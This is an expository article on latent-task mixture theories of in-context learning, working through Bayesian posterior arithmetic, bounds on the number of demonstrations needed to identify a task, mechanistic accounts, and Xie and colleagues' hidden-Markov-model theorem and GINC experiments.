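# Latent-task mixture theories of in-context learning and the number of demonstrations they require

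## The idea that a prompt reveals a hidden task

A language model does in-context learning when it performs a task using examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples before a question and let the model continue the text. Performance rose with the number of examples on most of the tasks they tried.

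*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns its highest probability to "Polish". Each complete line is a demonstration, which pairs an input (the name and "was") with an output (the nationality). The line break is the delimiter, the token or string that separates one demonstration from the next. "Marie Curie was" is the test input.

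GPT-3's correct answer is puzzling for two reasons. First, GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, not to learn from lists of examples. That training ended before anyone wrote the prompt, so the demonstrations can influence the answer only through the activations the network computes while processing them. Second, the prompt is improbable given the text GPT-3 was trained on. A biography gives one person's name, then nationality, then occupation, whereas this prompt goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that biographies almost never contain.

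### Text as a mixture of tasks

Latent-task theories assume that each training document was generated by first drawing a hidden, or latent, task (Xie and colleagues call it a concept) and then drawing words from that task's own distribution. The overall distribution of text is therefore a mixture of the task distributions. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the task from the opening of a document, because a biography, a recipe and a page of questions and answers continue differently. The theories hold that the same inference, applied to a prompt, identifies the task that the demonstrations share.

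A latent task in this sense includes the distribution of words and the format as well as the relation between input and output, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the framework. In the nationality prompt, the kind of names used, the "X was Y" phrasing and the link from person to country are all evidence of the task. Theories differ in how they represent the task formally. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model (a chain of unseen states that emit words), the topics of a topic model, and vectors inside a trained network.

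The view has two precursors. The first is the topic model, such as latent Dirichlet allocation (2003), in which each document has hidden topics that set the probabilities of its words. Xie and colleagues kept a hidden variable for each document but let it govern word order as well. Researchers usually fit topic models with explicit inference algorithms, whereas Xie and colleagues treated inference as a by-product of next-token prediction. The second precursor is the observation that ordinary text already contains tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that a general system should model p(output | input, task), and that plain language can specify the task. They found translations that writers had made in passing in WebText, their training set of about 8 million web documents. One example is a remark that the word "perfume"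 sounds better in French, as "parfum". They speculated that a large enough model would learn to infer and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

An invented mixture of two tasks is enough to define the remaining terms. Under the nationality task, the words after "X was" give the person's nationality with probability 0.9 and their occupation with probability 0.1. Under the occupation task, these probabilities are reversed. Each name is equally likely under both tasks, and the lines of a prompt are independent given the task.

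- The prior is the probability of a task before the prompt. Let it be 0.2 for nationality and 0.8 for occupation.
- The likelihood is the probability of the prompt under a task. Leaving out the names, which count equally, the two demonstrations have likelihood 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under nationality and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under occupation.
- The likelihood ratio divides the rival task's likelihood by the true task's. Here it is 0.01/0.81, or 1/81.
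- The posterior is the probability of a task after the prompt, in proportion to prior times likelihood. The products are 0.162 and 0.008, so the nationality task now has probability 0.95.
- The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood advantage of the true task over a rival, per demonstration, when the true task generates the data. "Albert Einstein was German" gives the nationality task an advantage of ln 9, about 2.20 nats (units of natural logarithm), and "Albert Einstein was a physicist" would take the same amount away. The nationality task produces the first kind of line nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, about 1.76 nats.

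### The predictive equation

If text really is a mixture, the laws of probability fix the best prediction. With θ standing for a latent task,

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt}) \; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Xie and colleagues use an integral instead of the sum to allow for a continuous range of tasks. The factor p(output | θ, prompt) is the prediction that someone who knew the task was θ would make for the test input. The factor p(θ | prompt) is the posterior, which weights that prediction by how probable θ is given the demonstrations. The sum includes every task in the mixture, so no step selects one task and discards the others, although the effect is similar when one posterior weight is close to 1. A predictor that follows the equation exactly is the Bayes-optimal predictor.

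In the invented mixture, "Polish" has probability 0.9 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task, and the equation gives:

| Demonstrations | Posterior of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

More demonstrations would push the last column towards 0.90 and no further, since the nationality task itself is that uncertain.

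The same arithmetic partly explains why improbable prompts work. Suppose the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" has probability one in a million under both tasks. That factor multiplies both likelihoods, so it cancels in the posterior. A jump does harm only if it is less probable under the right task than under a rival, and by enough to outweigh the evidence from the demonstrations. Xie and colleagues used this comparison to prove a theorem about the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, and Wies and colleagues (2023) later bounded the number that suffices.

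The equation describes the distribution of text, and it describes a language model only if the model has fitted that distribution. Xie and colleagues assume an exact fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says only that a sequence model that is optimal for its pretraining distribution approximates the posterior-weighted prediction. It calls this amortised inference, because the network learns a rule during training that maps prompts to predictions and does not apply Bayes' rule to an explicit prior each time it receives a prompt. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so a task with prior zero has posterior zero whatever the demonstrations are. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues that when an agent faces an objective absent from pretraining, the posterior therefore cannot select that task directly, though a plan might assemble it from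 subtasks that the mixture does contain.

### Identifying a task, predicting well, learning a mapping

Discussions of in-context learning often conflate whether the posterior concentrates on the right task, whether the prediction is good, and whether the model has learned a new mapping from inputs to outputs. These questions can have different answers.

A model can predict well without identifying the task. Suppose one task is to name a person's nationality and another is to name the present-day country of the person's birthplace. Einstein, Gandhi and Curie have the same answers under both, so the demonstrations do not change the tasks' relative probabilities, but the prediction "Polish" for Curie is still correct. Only a test input such as Rudyard Kipling, who was born in Bombay to English parents, would expose the ambiguity. A theory that counts the demonstrations needed to identify the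 task may therefore overestimate how many are needed to predict well.

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, measured a gap of this kind in trained models. Each input listed seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule using at most four of them determined a yes-or-no label. The prompts held 100 or 200 demonstrations, enough to exclude every other rule in the class. Four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, the newest from January 2025, labelled new inputs with accuracy between 0.67 and 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. When asked to state the rule, the models gave an equivalent one in at most 6 per cent of cases. They tended to list nearly all the attributes as relevant.

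A model's stated rule is imperfect evidence about its posterior, because a network might use a task in its computation that it cannot put into words. But the accuracies also indicate that these models had not identified the task, in the sense of concentrating their posterior on it. The rules were deterministic and only one was consistent with the demonstrations, so a Bayes-optimal predictor with its prior confined to that class would have made no mistakes. The models did make mistakes, though they still predicted well above chance.

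A model can also learn to state rules well and still apply them poorly. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to state rules, it recovered 96 per cent of unseen rules from demonstrations alone, but its accuracy at labelling new inputs fell from 64 to 50 per cent. Training on both objectives together brought both figures to about 97 per cent.

The question about new mappings goes back to the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues chose the term "in-context learning" to stay neutral on whether the model learns tasks afresh or recognises them from training, and described a spectrum between the two. They argued that the model must have learned translation in pretraining, whereas unscrambling words or using an invented word looked more like learning on the spot.

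Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, made the distinction testable. Under what they call task recognition, the prediction depends on the collection of inputs and the collection of outputs but not on which output belongs to which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

A model that only recognises tasks would answer "Polish" even if the prompt called Einstein Indian and Gandhi German. A model that learns tasks uses the way the prompt pairs names with labels. If a prompt replaced each nationality with an arbitrary number, only this pairing could show which number meant German. Pan and colleagues therefore used random labels to isolate recognition and arbitrary symbols to isolate learning.

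They also conceded that their "learning" might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern of the prompt to something from pretraining. This possibility makes a yes-or-no answer difficult. The numbered prompt reveals an old task if the mixture already contains one of the form "give each category an arbitrary code and keep to it", but the mapping is new if the mixture contains only tasks with fixed labels. Mao and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the model acquired the data-generating function during pretraining. This criterion is clear in synthetic experiments, where the researcher wrote the training distribution, but hard to apply to web text, where, as Xie and colleagues note, it is difficult to establish whether a given task occurs at all.

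### Accounts of mechanism

The predictive equation specifies which probabilities a good predictor should output, but not how a network computes them. Other research starts with the computation. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) hypothesises that the forward pass, the single sweep of computation from prompt to output, performs gradient-based optimisation of an internal loss built from the data in the prompt. The optimisation acts on an implicit model within the activations, while the stored weights stay fixed. Another account centres on induction heads, attention circuits that find earlier occurrences of the current token and read out what followed them. In the nationality prompt, that rule alone would propose "German" or "Indian" after "was", so a literal induction head cannot fully explain that case.

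Neither mechanism rules out the Bayesian description, because a network can compute posterior-weighted predictions, or approximate them, by gradient steps or by matching. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied an example that uses gradient steps. In their sequences, each token depends on one of several preceding positions, and hidden weights, drawn anew for every sequence, determine how often each position is used. These weights serve as the latent task. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses their posterior mean, which has no closed form. An estimate that takes less computation starts from equal weights and computes, for each observed token, the probability that each earlier position produced it. It then sums these probabilities along the sequence, scales and exponentiates the totals, and normalises the result. This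 is one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent suited to quantities that must sum to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that the estimate agrees with the Bayes-optimal predictor to first order, and built a three-layer transformer that computes it. Transformers that they trained from scratch had predictions and attention patterns close to those of the construction.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) provide comparable evidence for induction heads in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one, and compared the outputs with several Bayesian predictors. With few chains in the set, the network came to match a predictor that infers which chain produced the sequence and applies that chain's memorised transition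 probabilities. With many chains, it matched a predictor that estimates the transitions from the sequence itself and so works on chains outside the training set. They then traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring the change in the output, and found that the circuit behind the second behaviour was an induction head. Identifying a known chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating a new one, but it requires storing every chain in the weights.

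Finding an induction head therefore does not settle whether a model recognises tasks or learns them. In the networks of Gibson and colleagues, an induction head handles chains that were not in the training data. But *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), which reports separate attention heads for the two abilities, classes induction heads under recognition. Any given model also may or may not be compatible with the Bayesian account. A network can take gradient steps or match patterns and still make predictions far from the posterior-weighted average, and only comparing its actual predictions with that average can measure the difference.

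## The count when demonstrations are independent

If the demonstrations are independent draws from the task, elementary statistics gives the number needed for the posterior to concentrate on the right task. Lines of ordinary text influence one another, and later theorems require only near-independence, but these theorems build on the same arithmetic.

### Log odds and the KL divergence

Let θ* be the true task, θ a rival, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the input and output of demonstration i. After n demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives the rival's posterior odds against the true task:

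$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i, y_i \mid \theta)}{p(x_i, y_i \mid \theta^*)}.$$

The test input contributes one more factor, and so does an instruction if the prompt has one, but neither grows with n. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, so each demonstration raises the log odds in favour of θ* by the KL divergence, on average. Write κ for that divergence. A posterior of 1 − δ on the true task corresponds to log odds of ln((1 − δ)/δ), so with a single rival the log odds get there, on average, when

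$$n \approx \frac{\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)} + \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{\kappa}.$$

The first term in the numerator measures how much the prior disfavours the true task, and the second is the confidence required. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* derive these odds for in-context learning and use the law of large numbers to show that the log ratio per demonstration converges to κ in favour of the true task. This limit does not bound how far the log ratio may deviate from its average in a prompt of ordinary length.

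### A worked example

Suppose the true task is to label film reviews by sentiment, and the label agrees with the review nine times in ten. Under the rival task the labels are coin flips, so they agree half the time. The reviews themselves are the same under both. A label that agrees adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588 nats, to the log odds of the true task, and a label that disagrees subtracts ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.609 nats. The average is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, so κ is 0.368 nats. (*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) makes the same comparison between a biased coin and a fair one, to work out how many ratings can reveal a human preference.)

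A 99 per cent posterior requires log odds of ln 99, or about 4.60. From even odds, reaching that takes 4.60/0.368, or about 12.5 demonstrations. If the true task has a prior of 0.001, its log odds start at −6.91, and reaching the same posterior takes about 31 demonstrations. The low prior adds about 19 demonstrations, which matters because tasks in web text vary widely in frequency.

These are averages, and the scatter around them is large. The standard deviation of the evidence is 0.66 nats per demonstration, and it grows with the square root of n. After 13 demonstrations from even odds, the log odds have mean 4.8 and standard deviation 2.4. The posterior reaches 99 per cent only if at most one of the 13 labels disagrees with its review, which happens in 62 per cent of prompts. Making success likely takes roughly twice as many demonstrations from either starting point:

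| Requirement | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log odds reach ln 99 | 12.5 | 31 |
| At least 95 per cent of prompts reach a 99 per cent posterior | 27 | 54 |

The unlucky prompts also dominate the average error. After 13 demonstrations from even odds, the true task's posterior averages 0.94 over prompts, and it takes 28 demonstrations to bring that average to 0.99. A simple inequality explains the gap. Let ρ be the overlap between the two tasks, the sum over possible demonstrations of the square root of the product of their probabilities. It equals 1 if the tasks are identical and 0 if they never produce the same demonstration. The rival's expected posterior is then at most

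$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{p(\theta)/p(\theta^*)}\;\rho^{\,n}.$$

Here ρ is 0.894, so each demonstration lowers this bound by 11 per cent, whereas it lowers the rival's odds in a typical prompt by 31 per cent. The bound holds for every n, but it is somewhat pessimistic because it gives 36 demonstrations when 28 suffice.

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) uses an inequality of this kind to bound the error of in-context learning, and its bound also worsens as the prior of the true task falls. The result needs two corrections. First, the stated number of demonstrations amounts to ln(ρ/ε) for an error parameter ε, but the last step of the proof requires ρⁿ to be at most ε. With ρ = 0.894 and ε = 0.01, the stated formula gives 5 demonstrations, while the proof requires 42. Second, the paper assumes only that the true task differs from the average of its rivals. This allows one rival to be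 an exact copy of the true task, which no number of demonstrations could rule out. The argument holds if every rival differs from the true task.

### Many rivals

With more than one rival, the posterior mass on wrong tasks is at most the sum of the rivals' odds. Each term shrinks at its own KL rate, so after enough demonstrations only the closest rival, the one with the smallest KL divergence, still matters. The proof in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* bounds the sum, for large enough n, by

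$$(\text{number of rivals}) \times A \times e^{-\alpha n},$$

where A is the largest ratio that the prior, the instruction and the test input can together give a rival, and α is half the smallest KL divergence. The halving leaves room for fluctuations. Solving for n puts the number of rivals inside a logarithm.

The two effects differ greatly in size. Suppose there are a thousand rivals, each as probable beforehand as the true task and each 0.368 nats away from it. In the averaged calculation they add ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, to the numerator, and the count is again about 31. Distinguishing the true task from a single rival 0.05 nats away takes 92 demonstrations, starting from even odds. A crowded mixture of distinct tasks is therefore easier to sort out than two tasks that nearly coincide. The figure of 31 is slightly too low, because a few of the thousand rivals will fit the demonstrations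 by chance. Summing the ρ bound over the rivals allows for this. The resulting count still grows logarithmically with the number of rivals, but it is based on the slower rate.

The closest rival depends on the inputs in the prompt. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so it doesn't determine whether "USA" should give Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out "name the capital". Because the labels in this case are certain, one contrary demonstration eliminates a rival, and the KL divergence is infinite. The formula above would then give a count of zero, which is wrong because the prompt must still include an informative example. If a quarter of the countries drawn have a capital that is not their largest city, 16 demonstrations give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

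*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* reports a controlled experiment in which the candidate tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17, and the true task was addition. Each label was the correct answer with probability 0.95 and otherwise a random wrong answer. A fraction λ of the demonstrations used pairs on which all three operations disagree. The rest used (0, 0), which is uninformative because all three operations give 0. The KL divergence between addition and either alternative is therefore 5.41λ nats per demonstration.

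With λ at a quarter, 16 demonstrations supply 21.7 nats of evidence on average, enough to push a rival's odds below one in a billion. Yet across 2,000 simulated prompts, the exact posterior left an average probability of 0.012 on the two rivals. The main reason is that about 1 per cent of such prompts contain only (0, 0), and in those the rivals keep their prior share of two thirds. Small transformers trained to infer the task were even slower, with a mean error of 0.29 after 16 demonstrations. Their errors fell with more demonstrations, and fell faster when λ was larger.

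Natural-language prompts gave a similar pattern. The model had to name the sport associated with a country, and the demonstrations used either distinctive national sports or sports that several rules could explain. As the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight, the accuracy of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B rose from 42 to 60 per cent with the distinctive sports and fell from 27 to 20 per cent with the ambiguous ones. The two sets also name different sports, so this comparison isolates the effect of the evidence less cleanly than the arithmetic one does.

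### Evidence from the inputs

The likelihood ratio contains p(x, y | θ), the probability of the whole demonstration, which is the product of p(x | θ) and p(y | x, θ). The KL divergence is therefore the sum of a term for the inputs and a term for the labels, averaged over inputs. In the film example, the input term was zero. If nine in ten of the true task's inputs were film reviews but only half of the rival's were, and the labels behaved as before, the inputs would add 0.368 nats per demonstration. The number of demonstrations needed from even odds would then halve to about six.

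Theories differ on whether the inputs themselves can be evidence about the task. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* gives each task its own distribution of inputs. Li and colleagues draw the inputs independently of the task, so only the labels are informative. The first choice seems closer to web text, where the subject of a page is a good guide to what will be done with it. But the inputs then count as evidence for the true task only if they come from that task's own distribution. If someone wants sentiment labels for sentences from contracts, the inputs may favour a legal task, and the labels then have to outweigh that evidence.

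### A lower bound for any method

So far the count has concerned what a Bayes-optimal predictor achieves. A lower bound is available for any rule that reads n demonstrations and names one of two tasks, whatever computation it uses. Let P and Q be the distributions of the n demonstrations under the two tasks. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, from the late 1970s, puts a floor under the sum of the two error probabilities:

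$$P(\text{rule names } Q) + Q(\text{rule names } P) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q)}.$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. The rule with the smallest total error picks whichever task gives the demonstrations the higher probability. Its total error is the sum of min(P, Q) over all possible sets of demonstrations.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum times the sum of max(P, Q) is at least the square of the sum of √(PQ). The sum of max(P, Q) is at most 2.
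3. The sum of √(PQ) is the average, under P, of exp(−½ ln(P/Q)). By Jensen's inequality this is at least exp(−½ KL(P‖Q)). Squaring it and dividing by 2 gives the result.

Balanov, Bendory and Edidin (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models*, set out how this becomes a count. KL divergences add over independent samples, so the exponent is nκ. If both errors are at most δ, their sum is at most 2δ, and therefore

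$$n \ge \frac{\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}}{\kappa}.$$

In the film example, keeping both errors below 1 per cent takes at least nine demonstrations, since ln 25/0.368 is about 8.7. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor ½ to about 0.69, which raises the minimum to ten. The actual requirement is 25 demonstrations. The best rule then accepts the sentiment task if at most six of the 25 labels disagree with their reviews, and no smaller number of demonstrations keeps both errors below 1 per cent with a fixed cut-off. The bound has the right form but is too low by a factor of more than two here.

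The overlap between two tasks predicts the number of demonstrations required better than KL divergence does. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note that with equal priors the number of samples is proportional to ln(1/δ)/(1 − ρ), up to constant factors and for tasks that are not too far apart. They also derive the number for unequal priors, where it can depend on which of the two tasks is rarer.

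A low prior raises the count only when each demonstration provides little evidence. In their example, one task always produces the label A, and the other produces B with a small probability ε and A otherwise. The rare task has prior α, and the target overall error is α/10. If the rare task is the one that always produces A, the count is of order ln(1/α)/ε, because only a long run of A's can overcome the prior. If the rare task is the one that sometimes produces B, the count is of order 1/ε however small its prior, because a single B rules out the other task.

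The logarithm of the number of tasks also appears in lower bounds. Pensia and colleagues loosely interpret Fano's inequality to mean that the number of samples needed is at least the initial uncertainty about the task divided by the information in each sample. For a thousand equally likely tasks, the initial uncertainty is ln 1000, or 6.91 nats. If the inputs reveal nothing about the task and the labels are yes or no, each demonstration provides at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so no method can identify the task with 99 per cent reliability from fewer than ten demonstrations.

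### Predicting well before the task is known

All these counts are for naming the task. The error in a prediction is a weighted sum:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \theta^*) = \sum_{\theta \neq \theta^*} p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\,\big[\,p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \theta) - p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)\,\big].$$

Proofs usually replace the bracket with its largest possible size, 1, so their bounds require enough demonstrations to identify the true task. But the rival tasks that keep their posterior weight longest are those most like the true task, and for them the bracket tends to be small.

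If the rival in the film example has labels that agree with the reviews 88 per cent of the time instead of 50, the KL divergence drops to 0.0020 nats, and reaching a 99 per cent posterior from even odds takes about 2,300 demonstrations. But even with no demonstrations, the predictor gives the agreeing label a probability of 0.89, against 0.90 for someone who knows the task. Li and colleagues show the general scaling with two coins that land heads with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0.5 − Δ, which take on the order of 1/Δ² tosses to tell apart. Mistaking one coin for the other changes the predicted probability of heads by only 2Δ, so as tasks become more similar, the number of demonstrations needed to identify the right one grows faster than the error from choosing the wrong one shrinks.

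Some hidden variables cannot be identified from any number of demonstrations, but this does not harm prediction. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) analyses regression tasks in which a written description may be relevant to the task's coefficients. With many demonstrations, the data determine the coefficients, but the probability that the description was relevant converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Relevance affects the data only through the coefficients, so once these are known, further demonstrations provide no evidence about relevance.

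For prediction, there is also a count that does not depend on the separation between tasks. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, add up the log losses a model incurs as it predicts each example from those before it, and interpret the total as the length of a code for the data. The mixture gives any prompt at least p(θ*) times the probability that the true task gives it, so a Bayes-optimal predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task by at most ln(1/p(θ*)). With a prior of 0.001, the total excess is at most 6.9 nats for a prompt of any length, however similar the other tasks are, so the expected excess can be above 0.1 nats at no more than 69 positions.

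This guarantee covers inputs from the same source as the demonstrations. A predictor given mostly countries like Japan and France, where the capital is also the largest city, will have a low total loss but may still assign similar probabilities to Washington and New York when the input is the United States.

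## The theorem for mixtures of hidden Markov models

The counts so far are for demonstrations that are independent given the task. Xie and colleagues modelled each task as a hidden Markov model to allow for the dependence between lines of ordinary text. They proved that a Bayes-optimal predictor still finds the best answer if the evidence within each demonstration outweighs the disturbance from joining demonstrations.

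### Tasks as chains of hidden states

A hidden Markov model produces text from a sequence of unseen states. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state emits one token. In the nationality prompt, a state might pair a person with a property, so that (Einstein, nationality) emits "German". The latent task sets the transition probabilities. Under a biography task, the chain usually stays with one person and moves from name to nationality to occupation, while a library-catalogue task might take it from name to book title to year. Each pretraining document comes from drawing a task and running its chain for a fixed number of tokens.

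Prompts come from a different process than pretraining documents. Each demonstration has k tokens, of which the first k − 1 are the input and the last is the output. Its first hidden state is drawn from a separate start distribution, its later states follow the transitions of the true task θ*, and a delimiter marks its end. The text within a demonstration therefore resembles pretraining text, but the jumps between demonstrations, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", do not, because each new demonstration restarts the chain.

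Improbable joins affect the posterior only if their probability differs between tasks, and Xie and colleagues assume limits on how far it can differ:

- Certain delimiter states always emit the delimiter, and no other state does. A line break thus reveals that the chain is in one of these states, but not which one.
- From any state, the chain moves to any given delimiter state with probability above a under the true task and below b under every rival. The probability that a document begins in a given delimiter state lies between l and u under every task.
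- The prompt's start distribution is close to the distribution of states that follow a delimiter under θ*. The total variation distance between them is less than a quarter of the margin between the most probable answer and the runner-up.
- The true task belongs to the mixture.
- Under the true task, every transition has positive probability, some state can emit each token, and a document begins in any given state with probability at least s.

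### The proof

Write Sₙ for the n demonstrations and their delimiters, and define

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}} \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}} \mid \theta^*)}.$$

The posterior odds of θ against the true task are then the prior odds times exp(n·rₙ(θ)). If rₙ(θ) has a negative limit, the posterior weight of θ shrinks to zero exponentially in n. That limit was −κ for independent demonstrations, and the proof must show that it is still negative when the demonstrations depend on one another.

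1. **Split the prompt at the delimiters.** Once the hidden state at a delimiter is known, earlier text gives no further information about what follows. The probability of demonstration Oᵢ is therefore a sum over delimiter states d:

$$p(O_i \mid \text{earlier text}, \theta) = \sum_{d} p(O_i \mid d, \theta)\; p(d \mid \text{earlier text}, \theta).$$

2. **Bound the influence of earlier text.** Earlier text enters only through the last factor, which is below b for a rival and above a for the true task. Replacing it by these bounds adds at most ln(b/a) to the rival's log odds per demonstration.

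3. **Treat each demonstration as the opening of a document.** The remaining sum over d differs from p(Oᵢ | θ), the probability that a new document would begin with Oᵢ. Xie and colleagues use Bayes' rule to bound the difference, at a further cost of ln(b/a) + ln(u/l).

4. **Average over demonstrations.** What remains is the mean of ln p(Oᵢ | θ)/p(Oᵢ | θ*). The prompt draws its demonstrations independently, so the law of large numbers applies. The mean converges to the KL divergence of the prompt's distribution from θ* minus its divergence from θ. The first divergence is at most ln(1/s), because a demonstration in the prompt and one that opens a document under θ* differ only in their start state. The second is a sum over the k tokens.

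Step 3 has a gap because the assumption limits forward transitions into a delimiter state, while the step uses the probability that a delimiter state came before a given start state. The two probabilities agree only for chains that behave the same way in both directions. For other chains, the proof needs a separate bound on backward transitions, which would change the constants but not the form of the result.

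### The distinguishability condition

Together the steps show that rₙ(θ) has a negative limit if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \| \theta) \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}},$$

where

$$\varepsilon_{\text{start}} = \ln\frac{1}{s}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{delim}} = 2\ln\frac{b}{a} + \ln\frac{u}{l}.$$

KLⱼ is the average divergence between the prompt's distribution for token j and the rival's, given the earlier tokens of the same demonstration. Token j may be an input token or the output. The start term accounts for demonstrations beginning in states where documents seldom begin. The delimiter term accounts for line breaks being more probable under a rival than under the true task. If line breaks are much less probable under the rivals, b is smaller than a and the delimiter term can be negative, because the line breaks are then evidence for the true task.

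Both sides of the inequality are measured per demonstration, so if the condition fails, adding demonstrations cannot make it hold. If the tokens of each demonstration favour the true task by 2 nats but the joins favour a rival by 3, the rival gains a net 1 nat per demonstration. Longer demonstrations can help, because each new token may add to the left side while the right side stays fixed.

Theorem 1 states that if every rival satisfies the condition, then as n goes to infinity,

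$$\arg\max_y\, p(y \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}) \;\to\; \arg\max_y\, p_{\text{prompt}}(y \mid x_{\text{test}}).$$

The predictor's top answer becomes the best available one, and its error rate falls to the lowest achievable. The result covers only the top answer because, even with all its probability on θ*, the predictor would use a slightly different distribution of start states from the prompt's. The margin assumption keeps this difference from changing which answer ranks first.

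The theorem does not give a finite number of demonstrations that suffices, because its proof relies on the law of large numbers, which guarantees convergence but does not give a rate.

### When tasks are too similar

If tasks vary continuously, some rivals always fail the condition, because tasks arbitrarily close to θ* have a divergence close to zero. Xie and colleagues therefore bound the error when the posterior may settle on such a rival. For any rival that fails the condition, the divergences of a demonstration's tokens add up to at most ε_start + ε_delim. If this total is divided evenly among the tokens, the output token's share falls as 1/k.

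But the whole divergence could fall on the output token, so each of the two remaining theorems adds an assumption to prevent this. Theorem 2 assumes that the divergence at every position grows with the square of the distance between the tasks, at comparable rates across positions. In the film-review example, the reviews have the same distribution under both tasks and only the labels differ, so this assumption fails and the theorem gives no useful bound. Theorem 3 instead assumes that the length of the test input is random, which averages the error over positions. The demonstrations still all have length k, and Xie and colleagues left this mismatch to future work.

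They describe the resulting excess error as falling roughly as 1/k. That rate is correct for the divergence but too fast for the error. Their conversion from divergence to error inverts the function

$$g(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta) + (1+\delta)\ln(1+\delta)\big],$$

which is close to δ²/2 when δ is small. The bound on the excess error therefore falls as 1/√k for large k, so halving it takes demonstrations four times as long.

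### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC (Generative In-Context learning), a synthetic dataset. Each hidden state pairs one of 10 entities with one of 10 properties, and a fixed table assigns a token to each of the 100 pairs. The entity stays the same at each step with probability at least 0.9. Five tasks share the table and the entity transitions, but each has its own property transition matrix. The pretraining set had 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, with the five tasks equally likely.

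The test prompts held 0 to 64 demonstrations of length 3, 5, 8 or 10, with 2,500 prompts for each combination. The correct answer was always the most probable output under the true task, so a perfect predictor would score 100 per cent. Xie and colleagues trained transformers based on GPT-2, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations of length 10, the average accuracies over five training runs were:

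| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28M | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the problem easier even though there are more possible answers. The predictor must infer the current hidden state as well as the task, and with a larger vocabulary, fewer states emit the same token.

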